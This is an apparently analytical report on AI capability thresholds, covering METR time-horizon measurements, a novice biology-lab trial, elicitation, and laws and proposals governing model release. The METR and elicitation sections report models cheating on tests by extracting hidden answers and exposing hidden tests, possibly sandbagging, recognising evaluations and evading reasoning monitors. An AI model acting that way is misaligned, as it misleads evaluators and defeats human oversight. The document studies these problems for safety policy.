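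Long tasks matter most for measuring a strong model, and METR has few of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those, with estimates for the other 26. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with these tasks. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. An improvement to the test could therefore move a model across a threshold.

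### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 40-hour threshold

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work that exposed the hidden tests.

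Suppose a policy sets a threshold at 40 hours, about one working week. Whether Sol crosses it depends on how METR scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Crosses 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

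The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After discarding the attempts that involved cheating, METR had no results for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it had little data to constrain the curve. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and a company could reasonably write it into a policy beforehand, since stealing an answer is different from working it out. But Sol might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. In a binding rule, this method would also make a model that cheats more easier to release, because cheating lowers its score. A policy that counts "cannot rule out" as a crossing would avoid this problem here, but only narrowly, since the interval for the lowest estimate ends exactly at 40 hours.

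METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The conclusion was sensible, but METR reached it through the kind of informal expert judgment that a strict threshold is supposed to replace.

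METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts these models close to the invented 40-hour line.

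Errors in the human times matter when a model is close to a threshold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for such errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, enough to move a model from 30 hours to between 38 and 44. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is one blog post, but its main point follows from how METR builds the scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same but every horizon is wrong. That is a smaller problem for forecasting the trend than for applying a threshold, which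 depends on the horizon itself.

Agents' results on real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on their own in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On this evidence, the length of task at which the agents succeeded half the time was at most a few hours, rather than a week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

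Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do. He is probably right about research, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its human times reflect newcomers who lack context. But the two scales measure different things, which explains part of the gap between them. Breaking into a computer, for example, resembles METR's tasks more than ordinary research does, because the attacker can usually tell whether it has worked. A 40-hour threshold might therefore be too strict for automated research but about right for cyberattacks, even for the same model and score.

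### Novices in a laboratory

Biology thresholds usually describe help to a person, so the most direct test is to give a model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

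The tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The primary endpoint, the main result chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

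Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) managed this, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With numbers this small, the difference means almost nothing, since three more successes in the group with models would have made its rate nearly 40 per cent higher than the other group's.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 86 per cent.

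Other results also suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group took about six days less. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, but hardly anyone in either group finished.

The trial was too small for the effect it had to detect. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If a company takes "significantly help" to mean twice the chance of success, the result is compatible with crossing the threshold and with no effect. One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards for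 it because the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and the trial could not rule that out either.

A bigger trial would help with a threshold of that size, but not with one derived from a risk limit. In the earlier example based on the method of Koessler and colleagues, the company could accept adding at most one in 2,000 to an attempt's chance of success. Researchers would need nearly four million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase over a base rate of 6.6 per cent, and almost 80,000 in each group if the base rate were one in 1,000. Laboratory trials can show whether cheaper tests are roughly on the right scale, but nobody can run a trial large enough to check that limit directly.

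Even if the result had been precise, the trial's conditions differed from those of an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks, so an attacker would face more obstacles. But an attacker might also be better at using AI than the participants were. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

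The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task. A newer model that avoids these mistakes could remove an obstacle that held back many participants, which is a good reason not to use the 1.4 as an estimate for late-2026 models. The evidence on those models is mixed. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own tests in November found little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another outside tester, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions, and two experts thought the new Astra was weak at devising threats.

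### Why a low score can mislead

One possible reason for such disagreements is elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, without retraining it, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

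Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat test results as only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI does. But a model that fails after months of work by several skilled teams is still less likely to have the tested ability than one that fails after three days. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, but they doubt that evaluators currently are, especially compared with states.

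The problem is worse if a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may hold back its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it otherwise would. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

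This comparison covers only visible signs, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. Recognising a test also does not prove that a model did worse on purpose. Thezvi suspects that the new Astra was in effect sandbagging on biology, which would explain why the testers disagreed. But the testers may equally have asked different questions or elicited the model with different skill. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. METR took some comfort from how overt Sol's cheating was, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

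Most of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, but tasks that are tidier than real work make it look more capable, as OpenAI's research figures suggest. A company therefore cannot correct its score by adding a fixed amount.

### What a safety margin costs

The usual remedy is to set the threshold early, so that a warning comes before the dangerous ability. Suppose a company wants to act before a model's true horizon reaches 40 hours and thinks its measurements could be too low by a factor of 2.3. It then has to act when the measured horizon reaches 17 hours. If it tests only every six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, its models' horizons can also grow about threefold between tests. Allowing for both lowers the working threshold to about five and a half hours.

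On that trend, models pass five and a half hours about ten months before they pass 40 hours. If the measurements are accurate, every new frontier model tested in those ten months sets off a false alarm. A company that responds with closer monitoring can probably tolerate this, but one that has to withhold each model would fall almost a year behind its competitors, and its staff would have a strong reason to argue for a smaller margin. Testing every month would shorten the period of false alarms, because models would improve by only about a fifth between tests and the working threshold could rise to about 14 hours.

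A margin works only if someone can estimate the size of the error. For Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. A margin wide enough to cover that range would lower a 40-hour threshold to about 100 minutes. METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, already exceeds that, so models would have been crossing the threshold for a year and a half. A fixed rule for scoring cheating would solve more of this problem than any margin.

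Barnett and Thiergart raise the more fundamental objection that a margin assumes weaker, detectable abilities appear some time before the dangerous ones. The two may appear together, for instance when better elicitation improves both at once. The tools that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5 to 71 per cent would have pushed it past most margins without any new training. Their objection is a good argument for repeating tests when new tools appear, including on models already in use, but not for abandoning margins, which still help when progress is gradual.

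### Warning levels, outside tests and written assumptions

A company can add warning levels below a threshold, each with a modest response, instead of moving the threshold itself. This suits biology, where nobody can ethically test a whole attack. If a threshold refers to the finished weapon, a company can always argue that it hasn't been crossed because the model has not been shown to help with one of the steps. A warning level can refer to something researchers can measure, such as how much sooner novices learn to grow cells. If a model reaches that level, the company might add monitoring and pay for a larger trial. OpenAI has done something similar by starting to prepare for the Critical level in biology before any of its models has reached it.

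The more warning indicators a company watches, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If it watches ten and each goes off wrongly in 5 per cent of tests, a harmless model will set off at least one of them 40 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. In the laboratory trial, the benefit for cell culture was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but not among everyone enrolled. Anyone watching every task in both groups could have declared a warning, but one positive result from that many comparisons is weak evidence. The first response to a single warning should therefore be another test, and a restriction on release should require more evidence.

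Repeating tests outside the company reduces the influence of one team's mistakes. The benefit depends on the policy's rule for when testers disagree, as they did over GPT-6.2 Astra. The table uses invented error rates, in which each tester wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and assumes that the testers' errors are independent.

| Rule for a crossing | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
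|---|---|---|
| The only tester flags the model | 10% | 20% |
| At least one of three testers flags it | 27% | 1% |
| At least two of three testers flag it | 3% | 10% |

Requiring two of three testers to agree improves on a single tester in both columns. If a missed danger is much worse than a delay, the company may still prefer to act when only one tester reports a danger. If a model detects that it is being tested all three times, or all three teams overlook the same tool, the testers' errors are no longer independent, and two more low scores add little evidence that the model is safe.

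Outside testers also need time and access. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol's risk if they depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Even generous access may leave the answer uncertain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, the threshold the company had set. METR's best guess was that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it could have been from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and counting only that share gives a factor of about 1.8. Whether the best guess meets the threshold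 therefore depends on what one counts, as it did with Sol. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Barnett and Thiergart also argue that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For Sol, these would include that the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are about right, that cheating is not hiding real ability, and that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Writing these assumptions down causes no false alarms as long as a failed assumption has no consequences. But if a policy counts every unproven assumption as crossing the threshold, practically all strong models will cross it, because nobody can yet prove that a model is not sandbagging.

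A more useful version specifies in advance which findings make a test invalid. For example, a company could count cheating as failure but void the result if removing the cheating leaves any of the long tasks without data. METR's June evaluation would have been void under that rule, and the next step would have been a new test with tasks that are harder to cheat on, instead of an argument over which of the three estimates to use. The drawback is that the release of a harmless model that cheats a lot would also be delayed until somebody had built those tasks.

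## Laws and bills that give test results legal force

A company that sets its own rules for disputed scores or models that cheat on tests can drop those rules before a launch they would hinder. A law can make that harder. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed measures on the most capable AI models, but none blocks a release based on a test result alone. They mostly require developers to test their models, publish the results and follow a policy they write themselves. Stricter rules exist only as proposals, several of them written by the companies they would bind.

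### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding on a release. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

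Under SB 53, how far a test result binds a company depends on what the company committed to in its published framework. Suppose that a week before launch, Heron scores 68 on a biology evaluation with a threshold of 60. If the company committed in its framework to withhold any model over the threshold, releasing Heron on schedule would break the law. If the framework requires only that the chief executive consider the score, she may still release Heron, provided the company describes the result truthfully.

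The company could also weaken the rule in its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so it could release Heron a few days after the change and publish both the following month. If it broke the rule instead, the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a firm promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use.

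New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies said. Heron's result of 68 would have been evidence in a lawsuit about whether the release was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law, so the legal test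 is again whether the company followed its own framework.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Illinois's Senate Bill 315 and the other two state measures as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. If that is right, crossing the threshold would not by itself stop Heron's release in Illinois either. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He hoped disclosure would produce the evidence for a more precise law later.

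### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over a release. Developers must test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and must assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

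The Act sets no maximum score. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories define their own levels of risk and decide in advance what makes a risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their tests. They can proceed only if they find the risk acceptable, so Heron's company would have to apply its criteria to the model together with its safeguards. If it found the risk acceptable, it would send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and could launch.

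The company makes the first judgment in Europe, as it does in California. But the Commission can test Heron itself and disagree with the company, whereas California's attorney general has to show that the company broke its own framework or misled the public. The European arrangement is therefore closer to a presumptive threshold than California's, provided the Commission has the staff to read the reports and acts on them quickly enough.

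### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside his essay, would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

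These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted version, question the developer and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

The framework offers several ways to block or deter dangerous releases. In the main one, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In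 extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

Most of these grounds concern how the evaluation was done, which makes sense because a low score can prove so little. If Heron scored 41 but the evaluator had only three days with it, the agency could object to the evaluation without showing that Heron was dangerous. The framework is less suited to a bad result that arrives a week before launch. It requires a system card when the developer deploys a model, and the outside review covers the latest risk report, which may be months old, so Heron could be on sale before the agency had anything to review.

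Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary from early November by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a narrow power to stop a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce. The department could seek to halt the model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

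A score of 68 would not settle such a case, because the bill's figures set a risk threshold. The department would need to show how Heron's skill at laboratory problems could lead to an attack. In the earlier example, people with modest training make one attempt every five years. If Heron raised each attempt's chance of success by one in 20, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise by 1 percentage point. The attack could easily kill more than 50 people, but a judge might not regard that added chance as a near-term risk. The bill's figures, as Baker Botts describes them, specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely.

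The judge would therefore have to make the uncertain estimate that Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to make before any particular release depended on it. A fixed biology threshold would be easier to apply, and evidence could still show that crossing it was harmless in a particular case. The bill instead requires the government to prove the danger, probably in a hurry and against a company that knows its model much better.

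### OpenAI's test that cannot block a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a more limited role for the government. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, before releasing them. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model.

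Testing is mandatory, but if CAISI confirmed Heron's 68 and advised against the launch, the company could publish an explanation and launch anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this the point where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". Publishing a response could still embarrass a company that ignored good advice, and Khan thinks disclosure and liability for severe harm would together work for most of the framework. She finds them inadequate for catastrophes, because a lawsuit after a biological attack cannot undo the attack.

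The proposal also gives CAISI a deadline for finishing its evaluation. If CAISI misses it, for example because it has too few staff, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the rule would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can complete three evaluations in that time. If companies submit five models in the same month, two can be released before their tests are complete.

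OpenAI has a reasonable motive for the deadline, since an agency that could delay a release indefinitely would in effect have a veto, which it would not have under the proposal. But the law could instead grant a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline, as Khan suggests. This would give CAISI a second chance without letting it hold up a model indefinitely. Congress could also fund CAISI well enough to meet the deadline. A draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million a year, though Khan expects the shortage of qualified staff to be a bigger problem than computing power.

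OpenAI also wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could abolish SB 53's duties before CAISI had working test methods, leaving a period with neither set of rules. Anthropic's June framework would let federal law override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strongest proposals. Its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

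### The White House Accord and Amodei's five principles

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. If Heron's company had signed, it might have to show an auditor how it handled the 68, but the accord would not make releasing Heron illegal.

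Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company going back on its commitments could endanger the public. In his essay of 30 November, he therefore proposed five principles for federal legislation:

- Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
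- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.
- The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

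These principles go well beyond Anthropic's draft bill. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the government's power to block as subject to a defined administrative process, while the draft bill gives the decision to a judge. The principles also cover models that a company uses only internally, so Heron could be restricted months before its launch, when the company would have less money and publicity at stake. But the outline omits the details that would determine how strict the rule is, namely where the thresholds lie, who judges whether safety has improved enough, and whether crossing a threshold blocks the model automatically or only permits an official to block it.

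Once the law defines which models it covers, applying the waiting period requires no judgment about a model's ability to improve AI. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend it. If a company produces a frontier model every 120 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves each model 30 to 60 days to help with research before its successor is ready. An outsider with access to the company's records can check whether it waited 60 days much more easily than whether its safeguards are "sufficient". The drawback is that a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one.

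thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the reports and audits would restrain an unwilling company. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a developer could not easily game, and wants to know who would decide whether a report was good enough. This is a serious problem for any law that mainly requires documents. A power to block training or release would help, though only if officials were willing to use it after reading a report that looked complete.

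Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republican Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says this may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that he could veto a bill.

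### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, because people might not be able to control even a well-aligned system if they could not understand it. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

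The main requirement for the first threshold would be that developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI argues that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It also says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which shared standards would reduce by making other companies stop at the same point. Karnofsky cited the same disadvantage to explain Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause alone.

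OpenAI's proposal covers continued development as well as release. If Heron's training took it over a shared limit, the company would have to stop and meet the monitoring requirement, whatever Heron's later biology score. If Heron stayed under the limit but scored 68 in biology, the proposal would not by itself prevent the launch. OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but does not say whose judgment would prevail.

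### Why OpenAI proposed perplexity

A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, argues for perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the actual token at position *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, its log-perplexity is

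−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

with the sum running over all *N* tokens. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and a more recent model scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

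Pachocki's case rests on how developers build these models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a huge collection of text, and most abilities emerge as the predictions improve rather than being programmed separately. OpenAI's models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76. Ordinary tests become useless when new models all get nearly every answer right, but perplexity can keep falling. It could also indicate that a model is more capable before anyone knows which dangerous task to test for.

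Perplexity, which measures what a model learned during pretraining, can also detect progress from more efficient use of computing power, which a compute threshold misses. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was commenting personally, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that much recent progress comes from such efficiency.

Comparing scores between companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even if their models predict equally well. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, for a total logarithmic loss of 200 each. Company A's model divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while company B's uses 200 tokens and scores 1.00. If a shared rule required companies to stop when their score fell below 0.90, company A would have to stop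 and company B could continue.

Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, because both models would score 0.20, but differences in training data could still make the comparison unfair. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own company code, and a competitor's model trained mainly on other kinds of text might do worse on that sample without being less capable overall. An independent body could test all the companies' models on the same varied collection of text. It would have to keep the text secret, since a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but thinks companies could find a fair method if they were willing to share information.

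A fair comparison would still leave out much of what makes models capable. Letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity from pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and attributes most of the progress between them to later training and reasoning. A limit that allowed GPT-4 would therefore also have allowed GPT-5.2. A company nearing the limit could also keep making its models more capable by shifting effort from pretraining to later stages.

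A perplexity score also cannot show which particular dangers a model poses. The commentator Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers do not regard a low score as proof of accuracy and that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider scores from different companies directly comparable. It also reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Perplexity is therefore better suited to deciding when a model needs closer testing than to deciding whether to release it. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations but has not explained what should happen if they disagree.

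### Who would write the rules

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in comments reported by Freedom Bunker that companies with large legal teams could write rules that keep newcomers out. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that Anthropic would influence its own regulators because people and organisations close to it would carry out the evaluations.

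The usual reply to the objection that testing requirements burden newcomers is that small companies are exempt. Lawfare reports that Amodei cites the $500 million revenue cut-offs in SB 53 and RAISE, but that startups dispute whether these spare them the burden. Khan also expects audits and tests to be a costly hurdle for startups that grow large enough to be covered. That expense is real, but a startup with a model as dangerous as Anthropic's can do as much harm, so the objection is a better reason to change who pays for the tests than to drop them.

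Developers' influence over the tests themselves is harder to prevent. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, using the developers' own measurements. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Heron's company could accept a mandatory threshold of 60 without complaint if it had helped choose a hundred problems that were difficult for its models. Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise but wants the government to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say.

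Anthropic suggests protections against biased evaluators, such as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before evaluators take jobs at companies they assessed, and a common fund to pay for evaluations. An agency could also rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. Companies would then not pay their own examiners, but the government would still have to hire many of its experts from those companies.

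### Too much power, or too little

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could shut it down. A government with broad power to block models could punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic's June framework addresses this risk more fully than Le Pogam suggests. Its options include making the agency go to court, letting it act only on specified violations, not on its own view of the risk, and requiring equal treatment of models with equal capabilities.

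A clear threshold can limit officials as well as companies. If a law barred the sale of Heron after it scored 60 or more, an official who disliked the company could not block it for scoring 50, or quietly let a favoured company release a model that scored 68. If the score were only advisory and the official had full discretion, he could do either. But a fixed threshold also prevents a fair official from correcting an obvious mistake, such as leaked test problems, unless the law allows exceptions or a retest.

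Requiring court approval makes it harder for an agency to abuse its power, but a company could release a model, or thieves could steal it, before the judge rules. The framework suggests fast-tracked lawsuits and, for imminent catastrophic risks, temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. An agency could then hold Heron back briefly, but would need a court's approval to keep it off the market indefinitely.

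The draft bill may instead give the government too little power. Its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage exclude the risk of an attack that would seriously injure 40 people or cause $900 million in damage. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has reached these thresholds. The bill is meant to prevent such incidents and concerns what a model might do, so their absence does not prove that the thresholds are too high. Fifty casualties is also a small number compared with what a biological weapon could cause. The thresholds seem more restrictive for cyberattacks, since a model could make many damaging attacks cheaper to carry out without any single attack causing $1 billion in damage. Whether the bill covers such a model would depend largely on whether a judge could add together the damage from separate attacks.

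### A ban instead of a threshold

Other critics want to ban superintelligence rather than regulate progress towards it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In response to an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, Casar wrote that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

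Amodei opposes a halt because he is concerned about authoritarian states and because he expects great benefits from AI. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that companies could not build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he is confident about safety, or how he would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether a halt would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, since the argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply.

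Altman and Brockman take a position between the two. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they ask other companies to commit to the same. But they want to continue building more capable models as long as safeguards keep up.

A ban would permanently prohibit models that cross a threshold instead of delaying them, but it would still need a threshold. An official would have to decide whether a model was too powerful to control, ideally before its developer finished training it. If the threshold were too low, the ban would prohibit useful models that pose little danger, but if it were too high, the official might recognise a prohibited model only after someone had built it.

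## Which lessons from courts and prediction research apply to AI releases

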